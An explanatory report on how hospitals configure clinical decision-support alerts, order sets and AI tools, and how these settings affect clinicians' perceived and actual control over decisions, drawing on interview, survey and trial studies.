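# How the deployment of clinical decision support in hospitals shapes clinicians' control over decisions, and who answers for harm

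## Clinical decision support in hospitals and the settings that shape it

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, predictions or recommendations. It might warn a doctor that two drugs interact, or rank the patients on a ward by their risk of getting worse. The doctor, nurse or pharmacist who receives the advice is usually formally free to reject it. How free they are in practice, and how free they feel (their perceived control), depends a good deal on details that have little to do with medicine, such as whether the advice covers the screen or whom they have to phone to proceed. These details also come up when a patient is harmed and someone asks whether the clinician, the hospital or the software company should answer for it.

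Most of this advice reaches clinicians through the electronic health record, the hospital's digital patient file. By 2024 more than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States had a certified record, while in 2008 fewer than 10% had fully electronic systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC: EHR Adoption Among U.S. Hospitals Reaches Near-Universal Levels*. Order entry, where clinicians order drugs, tests and treatments, is the most important part of the record for decision support. Software can compare an order with the patient's drug list, allergies and laboratory results while there is still time to change it. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates American hospitals on safety, sets a standard for such systems in its *CPOE Evaluation Tool Guidance* (2025). Prescribers must enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders through a system with decision support, and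 the hospital must show in a test that the system can alert them to at least 60% of frequent serious errors.

### The kinds of advice

Drug-safety rules are the most familiar kind of clinical decision support. They have an if-then form, such as showing a message if a doctor orders drug B for a patient who already takes drug A. The message typically describes the interaction and the harm it could do. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that it often also recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug. Order sets are bundles of orders for a common task or condition, such as admitting someone with pneumonia, and some items may already be ticked. Someone has chosen what each order set includes, though clinicians may not think of it as advice.

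Risk scores come from statistical models, which use vital signs, laboratory results and other data to estimate the chance that a patient has or will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will deteriorate in some other way. The electronic health record may display the score or send an alert when it crosses a threshold. Imaging AI marks suspected findings on a scan or moves an urgent scan up the radiologist's list. Language-model assistants, the newest of these tools, summarize long charts, draft notes and answer questions about treatment.

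*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives the best recent count of AI-based decision support. In the 2025 survey it analyses, 81% of 2,203 American hospitals reported using some form of AI. Seventy percent used it to predict risks or health trajectories for inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 41% to recommend treatments. Hospitals used language models mostly for paperwork. Seventy-three percent had ambient documentation, in which software drafts the clinical note from a recording of the visit, and 33% used AI to summarise charts for nursing handoffs. Fifty-four percent selected "clinical decision support", but that category covers both predictive and generative tools, so the survey doesn't show how many hospitals let a language model advise on treatment. One person who knew the hospital's technology reported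 what each hospital had in use, and the survey doesn't measure how often clinicians look at these tools.

### The rule and its deployment

A clinician's experience depends on the model or rule that produces the advice and, separately, on its deployment. Deployment covers everything the hospital and its vendor configure about how the advice reaches people.

*CDS Hooks* shows the split clearly. This technical standard from HL7, an international body that sets standards for exchanging health data, defines how a health record can request advice from an outside service. At certain moments in the clinician's work, called hooks, the record sends the service some facts about the patient and the task. The service applies its rule or model, ideally within about half a second, and returns one or more "cards". A card may carry information, a suggestion to accept or reject, or a link to something longer.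 Under the standard, the record "may" then display the card, so the final step depends on the record and the people who configure it. An early draft let a service label a card "hard-stop", but HL7 changed that label to "critical" in version 1.0. The change fits the same split, in which the service can flag how urgent its advice is and the hospital's own system determines whether anyone has to stop. Many hospitals run their rules inside the record and consult no outside service, but the rules that generate advice are still distinct from the settings that control how it is presented.

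Hospitals do change how an alert is delivered while keeping its purpose. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a troublesome pop-up about patients who needed COVID precautions. A team worked with operational leaders to replace it with advice that served the same purpose without interrupting clinicians.

The separation isn't complete, though. In HL7's guide to drug-interaction advice, *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support*, the record sends mainly medication data when the doctor picks a drug, and further context such as laboratory results and past conditions when the doctor signs the order. A hospital that moves the advice earlier may therefore also make it less specific to the patient.

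### One drug pair, six choices

A patient with a mechanical heart valve takes warfarin, a blood thinner. *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* notes that warfarin is the only anticoagulant indicated for such valves, so the doctor can't easily switch to another. The patient develops a bladder infection, and the doctor wants to prescribe trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Researchers have studied this combination in a randomized trial of a computer block. Many antibiotics slow the breakdown of warfarin in the body, which strengthens its effect. Doctors track that effect with a blood test called the INR. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* reports that the risk of serious bleeding, including bleeding inside the skull, rises when the INR is above 3.5.

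Suppose a rule in the hospital's system produces this advice: "The antibiotic increases the risk of bleeding with warfarin; consider nitrofurantoin instead, or check the INR within three days." But this morning the patient told the doctor about having a bad reaction to nitrofurantoin years ago, and nobody has entered it in the record yet. The doctor therefore has a good reason to keep the original antibiotic and watch the INR. What happens next depends on six choices, none of which changes the wording of the advice.

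The first setting is where and when the advice appears. The record can trigger it when the doctor opens the chart, selects the drug or signs the order, the three moments that MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, uses to explain the standard. The advice can be passive, meaning that it is displayed or available, for example in a sidebar, without stopping the clinician's work, or it can be an interruptive alert, which the doctor must deal with before continuing. Some designs fall between the two, such as Stockholm's interaction checker, which *dfgcompare* uses as a case study. It grades drug pairs from A to D, with a colour for each grade, and the prescriber clicks to read the background. HL7 favours advice at drug selection, on the theory that it is less of a burden when it arrives while the doctor is still thinking. In a teaching hospital, the timing also determines who reads the advice,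 because a trainee may select the drug and a senior doctor may sign the order.

The hospital also chooses the defaults, which are the options that take effect if the clinician changes nothing. The bladder-infection order set could open with nitrofurantoin ticked for anyone on warfarin, and a doctor in a hurry would sign it without seeing a warning. Nitrofurantoin would be the wrong drug for our patient. A pop-up can also contain a default, if the highlighted button replaces the order and the plain one keeps it.

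Another setting is how hard it is to override the system, meaning to proceed against its advice. A soft stop is an alert that the clinician can dismiss alone, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop is a block that the clinician cannot lift, or can lift only by an outside step such as calling the pharmacy. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* makes a similar distinction, but usage varies. In ONC's *Computerized Provider Order Entry with Decision Support* (2025), a safety guide from the federal office for health information technology, a "hard stop" is an alert that requires the clinician to document a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* applies the term to any alert that demands a response. Under the definitions used here, both are soft stops if the clinician can get past them alone.

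Whether the clinician judges first is easy to confuse with when the advice appears. If the advice appears after the doctor has picked an antibiotic, the doctor has already formed a view and can check it against the advice. If the order set proposes nitrofurantoin before the doctor has thought about antibiotics, the doctor starts by reviewing the system's suggestion. A hospital could also require the doctor to judge first, for instance by having the doctor enter a treatment plan before the record shows the suggestion. With imaging AI, the equivalent question is whether the radiologist reads the scan before or after the marks appear.

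Alerts can go to someone other than the doctor. ONC recommends matching each alert to a person and a moment: the prescriber while selecting the order, the pharmacist while filling it, or the nurse while giving the drug. In our case, the advice might go only to a pharmacist, who might then phone the doctor. Some hospitals use both routes. At the large teaching hospital in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers receive alerts for very severe interactions, and pharmacists later review overrides and send a recommendation if they see a problem. They sent one for 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Unlike a pop-up, a pharmacist on the phone can hear about the reaction to nitrofurantoin and agree immediately.

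The log of clinicians' responses comes last. HL7's guide distinguishes four outcomes that the record can report back to the advice service: the clinician accepts the suggestion, ignores the card, dismisses it without a reason, or dismisses it with one. These outcomes show what clinicians did, but little about why. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the available reasons commit the clinician to a later step, such as ordering a monitoring test, which the clinician must then remember to do. Other users often cannot see the reason. If our doctor picks "will monitor INR" and goes off shift, the next doctor may never learn of the plan.

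Put together, these choices turn one piece of advice into quite different experiences.

| Form | What the doctor meets | What it takes to give the original antibiotic | What the log can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note in a sidebar | A line beside the drug list | Nothing | That the record displayed the note, not that anyone read it |
| Pop-up (soft stop) | A message over the order screen | A click, perhaps with a reason | The time of the override and any reason |
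| Block (hard stop) | An order that will not go through | A call to the pharmacy, and the pharmacist's agreement | The blocked order and the name of whoever released it |
| Preselected alternative | An order set with nitrofurantoin ticked | Unticking it and finding the other drug | The final order, with little sign that there was a choice |
| Pharmacist's call | A colleague with a question | A short explanation | Whatever the pharmacist writes down |

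### Who decides

The doctor in the example has usually had no part in these decisions. ONC advises hospitals to set up a governance committee of physicians, nurses, pharmacists, informaticians and IT staff, and to let clinical staff review a vendor's content before it goes live. HL7 also wants practising clinicians to take part, because the technicians who configure the system are unlikely to have the clinical knowledge to weigh the risk of too many alerts against the risk of missing a danger. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends limiting interaction alerts to severe risks and having a standing group track override rates.

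The vendor supplies the starting content, so much is already settled before any committee meets. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes two hospitals in Riyadh where some of the rules came from the knowledge base supplied with the order-entry system and local clinical pharmacists tailored the rest. Seven of the eleven types of drug alert included some local tailoring.

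In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, approve or build alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians or committees request an alert. Clinical leads review requests from their hospital, specialty committees such as medication safety decide on them, and an information systems team builds the approved alerts. The team often runs a new alert silently for a few weeks to see how frequently it would fire. Removing an alert is much harder. The team meets monthly to review alerts that clinicians almost never accept, but the committees that requested them tend to resist, and only zero to two of the thousands of alerts are removed each month. Most of the hospital's current alerts came as a bundle from outside vendors, with no ranking by how critical they are.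 One committee member said the balance tilted toward the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting", and another reported that colleagues did not trust clinicians to do the right thing unprompted. The study covers one hospital and a small set of volunteers, so the details may not apply elsewhere, but it shows that alert settings can reflect a judgment about the clinicians who receive them.

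In a large organisation, people much further from the bedside can choose the settings. In *Software is Policy*, Brunner, Cannedy and colleagues (2023) interviewed 29 members of the national councils configuring a new health record for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which was to replace about 130 local versions. The councils chose order sets, preset antibiotic doses and decided which professions could prescribe, for every hospital in the system. Interviewees expected less duplicated work but slower changes. One said that local technicians would once have built five short anaesthesia notes in about a day, but that after three years the new system still had none.

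Because so many parties are involved, the warfarin patient would meet different software in different hospitals. McEvoy, Sittig and colleagues (2016), in *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records*, concluded that drug interaction alerts were not standardized, even for drug pairs that experts consider high priority.

Predictive AI adds further committees. In a 2025 brief, ONC reported who was accountable for evaluating the models in 2024 at American hospitals that use predictive AI. Two thirds of these hospitals named a dedicated AI committee, 60% named department leaders, 56% the decision-support committee and 41% IT staff. Most named more than one of these, and a quarter named four. These answers concern the evaluation of models, and a hospital can carefully check a model's accuracy without anyone asking whether its advice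 should arrive as a note or a block.

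## Perceived control, actual control and professional autonomy

A doctor who wants to keep trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin can dismiss a pop-up with one click. How much control the doctor has depends on what "control" means, because the word covers several things and a doctor can have some without the others.

Perceived control is the clinician's sense of being able to follow, adapt or reject the system's advice, so researchers usually study it by asking clinicians. Actual control is the ability to reject the advice, given the clinician's time, information, skill and authority, and the consequences of refusing. Being able to dismiss the advice with a click gives the clinician only the authority. A doctor with thirty patients still to see may have permission to reject the advice but no time to work out whether they should. A new trainee may have time to question a recommended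 antibiotic but not know which others would work.

Professional autonomy is a profession's standing, as a group, to direct and judge its own work, and it covers much more than individual treatment choices. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, found no agreed definition and used a list of seven components from earlier work by Schulz and Harrison. Four are clinical: which patients to accept, how to diagnose and treat them, who evaluates the care, and how far doctors direct other professionals. The other three are social and economic: the choice of specialty and workplace, earnings, and the kind and amount of work. A drug alert mainly affects diagnosis and treatment, while a log of overrides that managers read also affects the evaluation of care.

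An individual can lose control while the profession keeps its autonomy. Suppose the hospital's own infectious-disease doctors write a rule that blocks an antibiotic for anyone on warfarin. Doctors still direct medical work, but the doctor at the bedside can no longer decide whether a patient on warfarin gets the drug. If an insurer wrote the rule and every doctor could ignore it, individual doctors would keep control but the profession would lose autonomy. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in its framework, which lists professional autonomy among the structural conditions of a profession and treats the individual's use of discretionary judgment as a personal quality.

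Trust is also distinct from control. It is an attitude towards the system, roughly the belief that its advice is competent and well meant, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on that advice. A clinician can trust a system and still be free to reject its advice, or distrust it and comply because a hard stop leaves no alternative. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, found that 75% expressed some or strong trust in AI for stable ward patients, but only 44% did for critically ill patients in intensive care. Clinicians may have the same authority to overrule the AI in both settings, but they probably have less time to do so in intensive care, where they trust it less.

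Reliance can also be right or wrong, whether or not it is freely chosen. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reliance on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model with the correctness of its answers. With the "agentic" version, physicians relied on a wrong answer in 49 cases and distrusted a correct one in 5. With the other version, the counts were 67 and 37. These figures show how well reliance matched accuracy, but they do not measure control, because a physician who relied on a wrong answer may have been free to refuse it.

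Control over a decision about one patient differs from control over the tool, which is the ability to change what the system advises, when the advice appears and whom it interrupts. A doctor may override the warfarin alert every week for years and have no way to stop it from appearing. Khan and Schnipper found committees at Brigham and Women's Hospital reluctant to retire alerts. Members of these committees have control over the tool, and their choices affect thousands of decisions that they never see. Control over the tool can be personal, when a clinician adjusts the settings, or collective, when clinicians help to design the system. Grosser and colleagues found both in the literature, though the physicians in one study saw no need to customise AI tools for themselves.

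### Hard cases

Suppose the bladder-infection order set opens with nitrofurantoin ticked, and a doctor signs it without thinking about the choice. If asked later, the doctor will describe a free choice, so perceived control is high. Actual control is harder to judge. It is an ability, and people don't lose an ability by not using it. The doctor could have unticked the box. But the ability depends on information, and a doctor who didn't notice that someone else had preselected the drug lacked some of it. Steering arguably leaves actual control intact if the clinician can see the preselection and has time to reconsider it, and reduces that control otherwise.

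Doctors' own reports can't settle how much control they have over a decision, because their feelings can change when their performance doesn't. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics worked through cases with and without an AI assistant. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly with the assistant, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. Confidence isn't the same as perceived control, but both are self-reported, and there is no reason to think people are better at noticing what influences them than at noticing their own errors.

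A nurse may expect a reprimand for declining the system's recommendation even though the hospital's written policy allows it. The nurse's perceived control is then low, but actual control depends on the manager. If the manager would reprimand the nurse, actual control is low too, because the reprimand is one of the consequences that count towards it, and the policy gives the nurse less freedom than it appears to. If the manager would back the nurse, the nurse has actual control without knowing it. An observer couldn't tell these cases apart, since the nurse complies in both. The hospital would have to change how the manager behaves in the first case, while in the second someone only has to talk to the nurse.

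Low reliance on a decision support system is not a sign of high control. A doctor who dismisses every alert unread doesn't rely on the system at all, and looks free because nobody objects to the 100% override rate. But this doctor hasn't rejected the advice in any useful sense, because rejecting advice involves knowing what it is. If there was time to read the alerts, the doctor had control and didn't exercise it. If there are so many alerts that reading them all would make the job impossible, the doctor lacks the time needed for actual control over each decision.

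### Felt control in four Italian hospitals

Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues (2017) put perceived control at the centre of their findings in *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* They interviewed 30 people in four Italian hospitals between 2014 and 2016: 13 doctors, eight nurses, five managers and four IT staff. The interviews covered clinical decision-support systems that use published evidence to give advice on diagnosis, drugs and tests. A cancer hospital and a general hospital already used such a system. The other two were an orthopaedic hospital that still worked on paper and an orthopaedic research hospital with an electronic health record. Neither had such a system yet, so the 14 interviewees who worked there had no system advice to override at work.

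Liberati and colleagues describe the adoption of these systems as a negotiation of control between the system and its users. They grouped what people told them into six "positions", ordered from least to most perceived control.

In position 1, doctors see medicine as a craft that they learn by watching experts, and they have little use for research evidence or computers. None of the interviewees held this view, though some attributed it to colleagues. In position 2, titled "Either me or it", doctors see the system as a threat to their judgment and feel they can only reject it or obey it. One physician found the thought of being replaced by a computer humiliating.

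Clinicians in position 3 are calmer. They now see the system as something people made, and want to know who chose the evidence and whether it is up to date. A manager worried that young physicians would "switch their brains off". People in position 4 admire the system as a tool for others. Surgeons recommended it for physicians, a senior doctor for juniors, and a hospital physician for general practitioners.

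By position 5, clinicians see the system as a "stupid machine" that sometimes catches a mistake, and the decision as clearly the doctor's. Their complaints become practical. One physician said people start ignoring alerts once most of them turn out to be useless, which is how doctors come to dismiss every alert unread. In position 6, clinicians reshape the system to suit their work. One, for example, wanted to make it send an antibiotic alert only after a set time. Some interviewees could describe this stage, but none thought their hospital had reached it.

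The fear of courts belongs to position 2. A physician at the orthopaedic research hospital imagined leaving the system switched off, something unrelated going wrong, and a judge asking why the doctor hadn't used it. "It can be used against us", the physician said. At the cancer hospital, which had a system, an IT worker reported that doctors wanted to know what would happen if they refused a recommendation. Doctors worry that the system makes any departure from the guideline visible to people without medical training, who may judge them by the guideline alone. Courts may not reason this way, but a doctor who believes they do will feel less free, like the nurse who expects a reprimand.

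A surgeon had the same worry about nurses, who might read the recommendation and conclude that the doctor had made a mistake. This worry concerns professional autonomy as much as any one decision, because it is about who may judge medical work. At the general hospital, where a system was in use, a nurse described checking prescriptions against its recommendations and said that most doctors didn't mind.

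Liberati and colleagues found no simple match between how well equipped a hospital was and how relaxed its staff were about decision support. People in the same hospital often took quite different positions, and the cancer hospital, which had a modern record and decision support, still had some of the strong objections of position 2. However, positions 5 and 6 appeared only in the hospitals that used a system. Liberati and colleagues suggest that the worst obstacles may exist before a system arrives, and that using it may ease them.

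That is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because nobody interviewed the same people before and after their hospital introduced a system. Both hospitals without a system were orthopaedic, and some interviewees there thought published evidence had little to offer surgeons, so the difference may be due to specialty.

The ordering also mixes several notions. The study placed the positions along two scales, trust in scientific evidence and familiarity with information technology, and combined them into degrees of perceived control. A clinician could score high on both and still face a hard stop daily. Position 2 concerns a decision about a patient, whereas the control in position 6 is mostly over the tool. The study also recorded what people said about control, not what they did when the system disagreed with them.

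### Felt autonomy in surveys and reviews

Questionnaires can reach many more people but give less detailed answers. For *Intention to adopt clinical decision support systems in a developing country*, Sambasivan, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues (2012) surveyed doctors in 12 hospitals in and around Kuala Lumpur in 2010 and analysed 309 replies. They defined perceived threat to professional autonomy as the belief that using a system reduces a doctor's control over the conditions, processes or contents of the work. The average perceived threat was 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the middle.

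Doctors who felt more threatened were less inclined to use such a system. The standardised coefficient was −0.397, so a doctor one standard deviation higher on threat was about 0.4 standard deviations lower on intention to use it, with the other factors in the model held constant. Doctors who expected the system to improve their work were more inclined to use it, and this effect was about the same size (0.403). Those involved in planning and introducing the system also had a stronger intention to use it (0.236).

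Involvement is a form of control over the tool, but doctors who had more say in the system tended to feel only slightly less threatened by it (a correlation of −0.125). This fits the idea that the two kinds of control are distinct, although a survey at one point in time can't show causation. A bigger limitation is that about 90% of the doctors had little or no experience with decision support, so they were mostly rating something they had to imagine. The survey also measured their intentions, not their later behaviour.

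The meaning of a threat score depends on the survey questions. Jansen-Kosterink, van Velsen and Cabrita (2021) surveyed 98 Dutch clinicians, 71% of them in primary care, who had watched a short animation about a system for back pain. Their paper, *Clinician acceptance of complex clinical decision support systems for treatment allocation*, prints all six threat statements. Three said the system would reduce the respondent's control over clinical decisions, discretion over patient care and control over each step of care. The other three concerned monitoring by outsiders, control over scarce resources, and whether the system was good for the medical profession as a whole.

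The answers to that last group of three statements didn't fit statistically with the rest, so the authors dropped all three. They were the statements closest to professional autonomy in the collective sense. The scale has "professional autonomy" in its name, but the remaining statements measured how much personal control people expected to lose. This is one small survey, but it is a good reason to read the items before comparing scores. The survey also asked separately about trust, and the answers on trust and on threat formed distinct groups, as expected if these are different attitudes.

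The largest review of the subject, *Exploring the role of professional identity in the implementation* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024), covered 131 studies, 35 of them in primary care. It is about professional identity, meaning how people see themselves as members of a profession. The reviewers counted 58 reports of a perceived threat to professional control, autonomy, responsibilities or role, and 15 reports of an enhancement. These are counts of reports, so they don't show how many clinicians felt either way. The category also combines control and autonomy, which this section treats separately.

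Perceived control varied with profession and rank. Nurses often felt that decision support increased their control, because it gave them a basis for questioning a prescription or handling a complicated case alone. Physicians' sense of threat stayed fairly constant from early trials to long-term use. In one reviewed study, junior doctors felt more autonomous with the system because they depended less on senior colleagues, while the senior doctors insisted on not giving up their autonomy to it. The same software can therefore raise one clinician's perceived control and lower another's, and a hospital-wide average would hide both effects.

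*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped findings from 67 hospital papers by the time since the system's introduction. Studies from two to five years after introduction often reported that clinicians combined the advice with their own judgment and rejected it when the two conflicted. This is weak evidence that clinicians feel more in control as they get used to a system, because only six papers covered that period, against 28 for the first six months, and different papers dealt with different systems and people. None had set out to follow change over time. The reviewers also excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers that didn't report how long the system had been in use. Autonomy was only one of the 132 factors they coded.

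Behrens, Noteboom and Brooks (2026), in *Provider Perspectives on Sociotechnical Alignment of Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US Department of Veterans Affairs about a tool whose guidelines and recommendations are maintained by pharmacy staff. The clinicians valued the tool as support but wanted to keep the final judgment, and they bypassed or overrode advice that conflicted with their clinical intuition. They also wanted more control over the tool itself, and complained that they couldn't save favourite order sets. Behrens and colleagues conclude that adoption increases when clinicians can override the tool. Eleven interviews without usage data can't show that, but they do show that these clinicians cared about being able to override it. The interviews took place in 2022 and 2023, so they describe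 older software than the publication date suggests.

Much of the older research on AI has a similar problem. Grosser and colleagues found seven qualitative studies of AI and physician autonomy from before November 2023. Only one deliberately recruited doctors who had used medical AI, and the others showed people written scenarios or videos. Only one made autonomy its explicit focus. Five of the seven reported fears that AI would reduce doctors' control over decisions, and four reported that AI might increase it, particularly for less experienced doctors.

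More recent studies of people who have used or encountered these tools still find a split by profession. The 20 Dutch hospital physicians whom Lamberts and colleagues interviewed from December 2024 to March 2025 worried about losing skills and having less room for independent judgment. They could decide for themselves what counted as AI, so their worries concern a mixture of technologies. In *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, a 2026 pretest of an interview guide, participants mentioned benefits for autonomy only outside the clinical components. By contrast, 13 of the 14 nurses in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described AI as supporting their decisions, and some spoke of greater confidence and autonomy. The authors caution that these are perceptions and don't demonstrate better decisions.

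In a 2025 survey pilot, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, the professionals who responded tended to think that their autonomy was safe as long as they could ignore the AI, but they expected to have to follow it in future.

Clinicians also resist giving up the final decision. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) asked them about AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions of any kind and for refills of high-risk drugs, and was highest, at 23.5%, for low-risk refills in patients without complex conditions. Most respondents were familiar with the technology, since 86% used AI in their current role. Requiring a signature protects clinicians' formal authority, but a clinician who signs a long queue of refills at the end of a shift may have little actual control over any of them.

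### Why an override rate does not measure control

All of this evidence is mainly about what clinicians feel, expect or say they do.

| Study | Setting | How it captures control | Felt or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberati and colleagues | 30 staff in four Italian hospitals | Interviews, grouped by trust in evidence and familiarity with technology | Felt |
| Sambasivan and colleagues | 309 doctors in 12 Malaysian hospitals | Agreement with statements about a threat to autonomy | Felt, mostly about a system they had not used |
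| Ackerhans and colleagues | 131 studies, including 35 in primary care | Count of reported threats and enhancements | Felt |
| Newton and colleagues | 67 hospital papers | Autonomy as one of 132 factors | Both, but more often from surveys than from system data |
| Behrens and colleagues | 11 clinicians in Veterans Affairs | Interviews about one tool | Felt, with their own accounts of workarounds |

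The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians override, doesn't measure their control, though hospitals may be drawn to it because it records behaviour. Control concerns what clinicians can do when they disagree with an alert, and the log doesn't record whether they disagreed.

A little arithmetic makes the problem plain. Let *d* be the share of alerts that clinicians disagree with, *c* the share of those that they override, and *e* the share of the remaining alerts that they override anyway. Then

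override rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *e*

The quantity closest to actual control is *c*. Two wards where *e* is zero can have the same override rate but different values of *c*. If clinicians on the first ward disagree with 45 of every 100 alerts and override all 45, the override rate is 45%. The rate is the same on the second ward if clinicians disagree with 90 alerts but manage to override only half of them, because overriding the rest would mean a phone call or an argument with a superior. Clinicians on the second ward therefore fail to act on their judgment in half of the cases where they disagree, which the override rate doesn't show.

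In practice, *e* is not zero. Ackerhans and colleagues cite a study in which junior doctors mostly wanted to accept the system's antibiotic recommendations but had to override them when a senior colleague had chosen something else. Each of those overrides looks like independent judgment in the log, but the junior doctor was not free to exercise any. Doctors who dismiss alerts without reading them also add to *e*, because they have not formed a view on the recommendation.

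Sometimes the log is even wrong about whether the clinician followed the advice. The warfarin alert suggested either switching to nitrofurantoin or checking the INR, so a doctor who keeps the original antibiotic and orders the test has followed it. But if the pop-up only has buttons to change the drug or keep it, the system will probably record an override.

A low override rate is just as ambiguous. Clinicians may comply because the advice is good, because they fear a reprimand, because a hard stop blocks them from proceeding, or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when their own judgment or other evidence should prevail.

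Interviews and questionnaires can reveal those reasons, but they can't show whether a clinician who feels free would actually get an order through at night. Studies therefore need evidence of both perceived and actual control over the same decisions, but few have it. About half of the hospital papers that Newton and colleagues reviewed used surveys, and 19% used system data. Only 12 of the 67 combined two or more methods at the same point in time, most often interviews and observation.

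An experiment from outside medicine shows how researchers could directly measure the effect of design on perceived control. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025), people replied to emails without AI, with an AI tool that they prompted themselves, and with one that asked them questions. They rated their sense of control significantly lower with the question-asking tool than in either of the other conditions. A hospital version could show clinicians the same drug advice as a sidebar note, a soft stop and a preselected order. Researchers would have to record what clinicians thought of the advice, as well as how free they felt and what they finally ordered, because without clinicians' opinion of the advice, researchers still could not work out *c*.

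## Advice that interrupts and advice that waits to be opened

An interruptive alert lets the hospital choose when a clinician reads advice, before the clinician decides whether to accept or reject it. Passive advice leaves the timing to the clinician, who on a busy night may never open, for example, a note about warfarin.

Advice that interrupts and advice that waits to be opened can each reduce clinicians' actual control, in different ways. An interruption takes time and attention, even from clinicians who already knew the information in the alert. An unopened note takes neither, but the clinician then decides without the information in it. So a hospital can't maximise clinicians' control just by making all its advice passive.

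A lot also depends on what the clinician is doing when the advice appears.

### On opening the chart

An alert that appears when a clinician opens the chart reaches nearly everyone who treats the patient. But it appears before the clinician has done anything to indicate why they opened the chart, and they may only want to read a scan report.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of an alert of this kind at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury, an abrupt decline in kidney function, causes no symptoms, and clinicians often miss it. Between March 2018 and December 2019, software in the record randomly assigned 6,030 inpatients with the condition to alerts or usual care. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could enter orders opened the chart.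 Clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing that the patient had kidney injury, but it still appeared for their colleagues. The pop-up linked to an order set of low-risk tests and did not recommend a treatment.

The software generated 226,316 alerts for the 6,030 patients, or about 38 each, counting the silent alerts it logged for the usual-care group. The median patient's alerts went to seven clinicians. When Wilson and colleagues planned the trial, they judged that a pop-up would have to reduce bad outcomes by about a fifth to justify interrupting clinicians. The trial found no reduction. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group.

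The pop-up slightly changed what clinicians did. They ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of the others. They added kidney injury to the problem list for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% of the others. The trial did not measure how clinicians felt about the pop-up.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) under usual care. There was no such increase at the four teaching hospitals, where the relative risk of death was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.06).

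The software randomized patients within each hospital, so sicker patients at smaller hospitals don't explain the gap. The researchers had also added a test for differences between hospitals to their protocol before alerts began at either of these two. But they split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the finding rests on 92 deaths. According to a 2024 review, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Wilson and colleagues considered the harm real and suggested unnecessary intravenous fluids as one possible cause. Yet the changes in care that the trial recorded did not appear to account for the deaths. Nobody has a good explanation, and chance remains possible. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an alert is harmless because clinicians can dismiss it.

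The same review pooled the trials of kidney-injury alerts and concluded that the alerts probably do not reduce deaths by 10% or more. It also linked them to more dialysis and more consultations with kidney specialists, so clinicians react to the alerts, though not always in ways that clearly help patients.

Wilson later led a trial of a narrower alert, with more than 5,000 participants. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, the alert covered only patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. Clinicians who got the alert stopped those drugs significantly more often, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The narrower alert prompted clinicians to reconsider a specific decision, while the earlier one mostly notified them of a diagnosis.

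### A risk score with no suggestion attached

Some alerts give clinicians information and let them decide what to do with it. The REVEAL-HF trial, which reported in 2021, tested one for patients in hospital with heart failure. According to DocWire News, clinicians at four Yale-affiliated hospitals saw a visual alert showing the patient's risk of dying within a year. Many risk scores for heart failure existed at the time, but clinicians rarely used them because the scores did not fit easily into their work. The alert was meant to solve this problem by putting the risk estimate in the patient's record.

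Risk-score alerts did not measurably improve hospitalization or mortality among heart failure patients, according to AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction*. The alert group had 1,590 patients, and 1,534 received usual care. The Hospitalist reported that doctors did not change their treatment choices either. Tariq Ahmad, who presented the results, said they called into question the idea that accurate prognostic information alone leads to better decisions.

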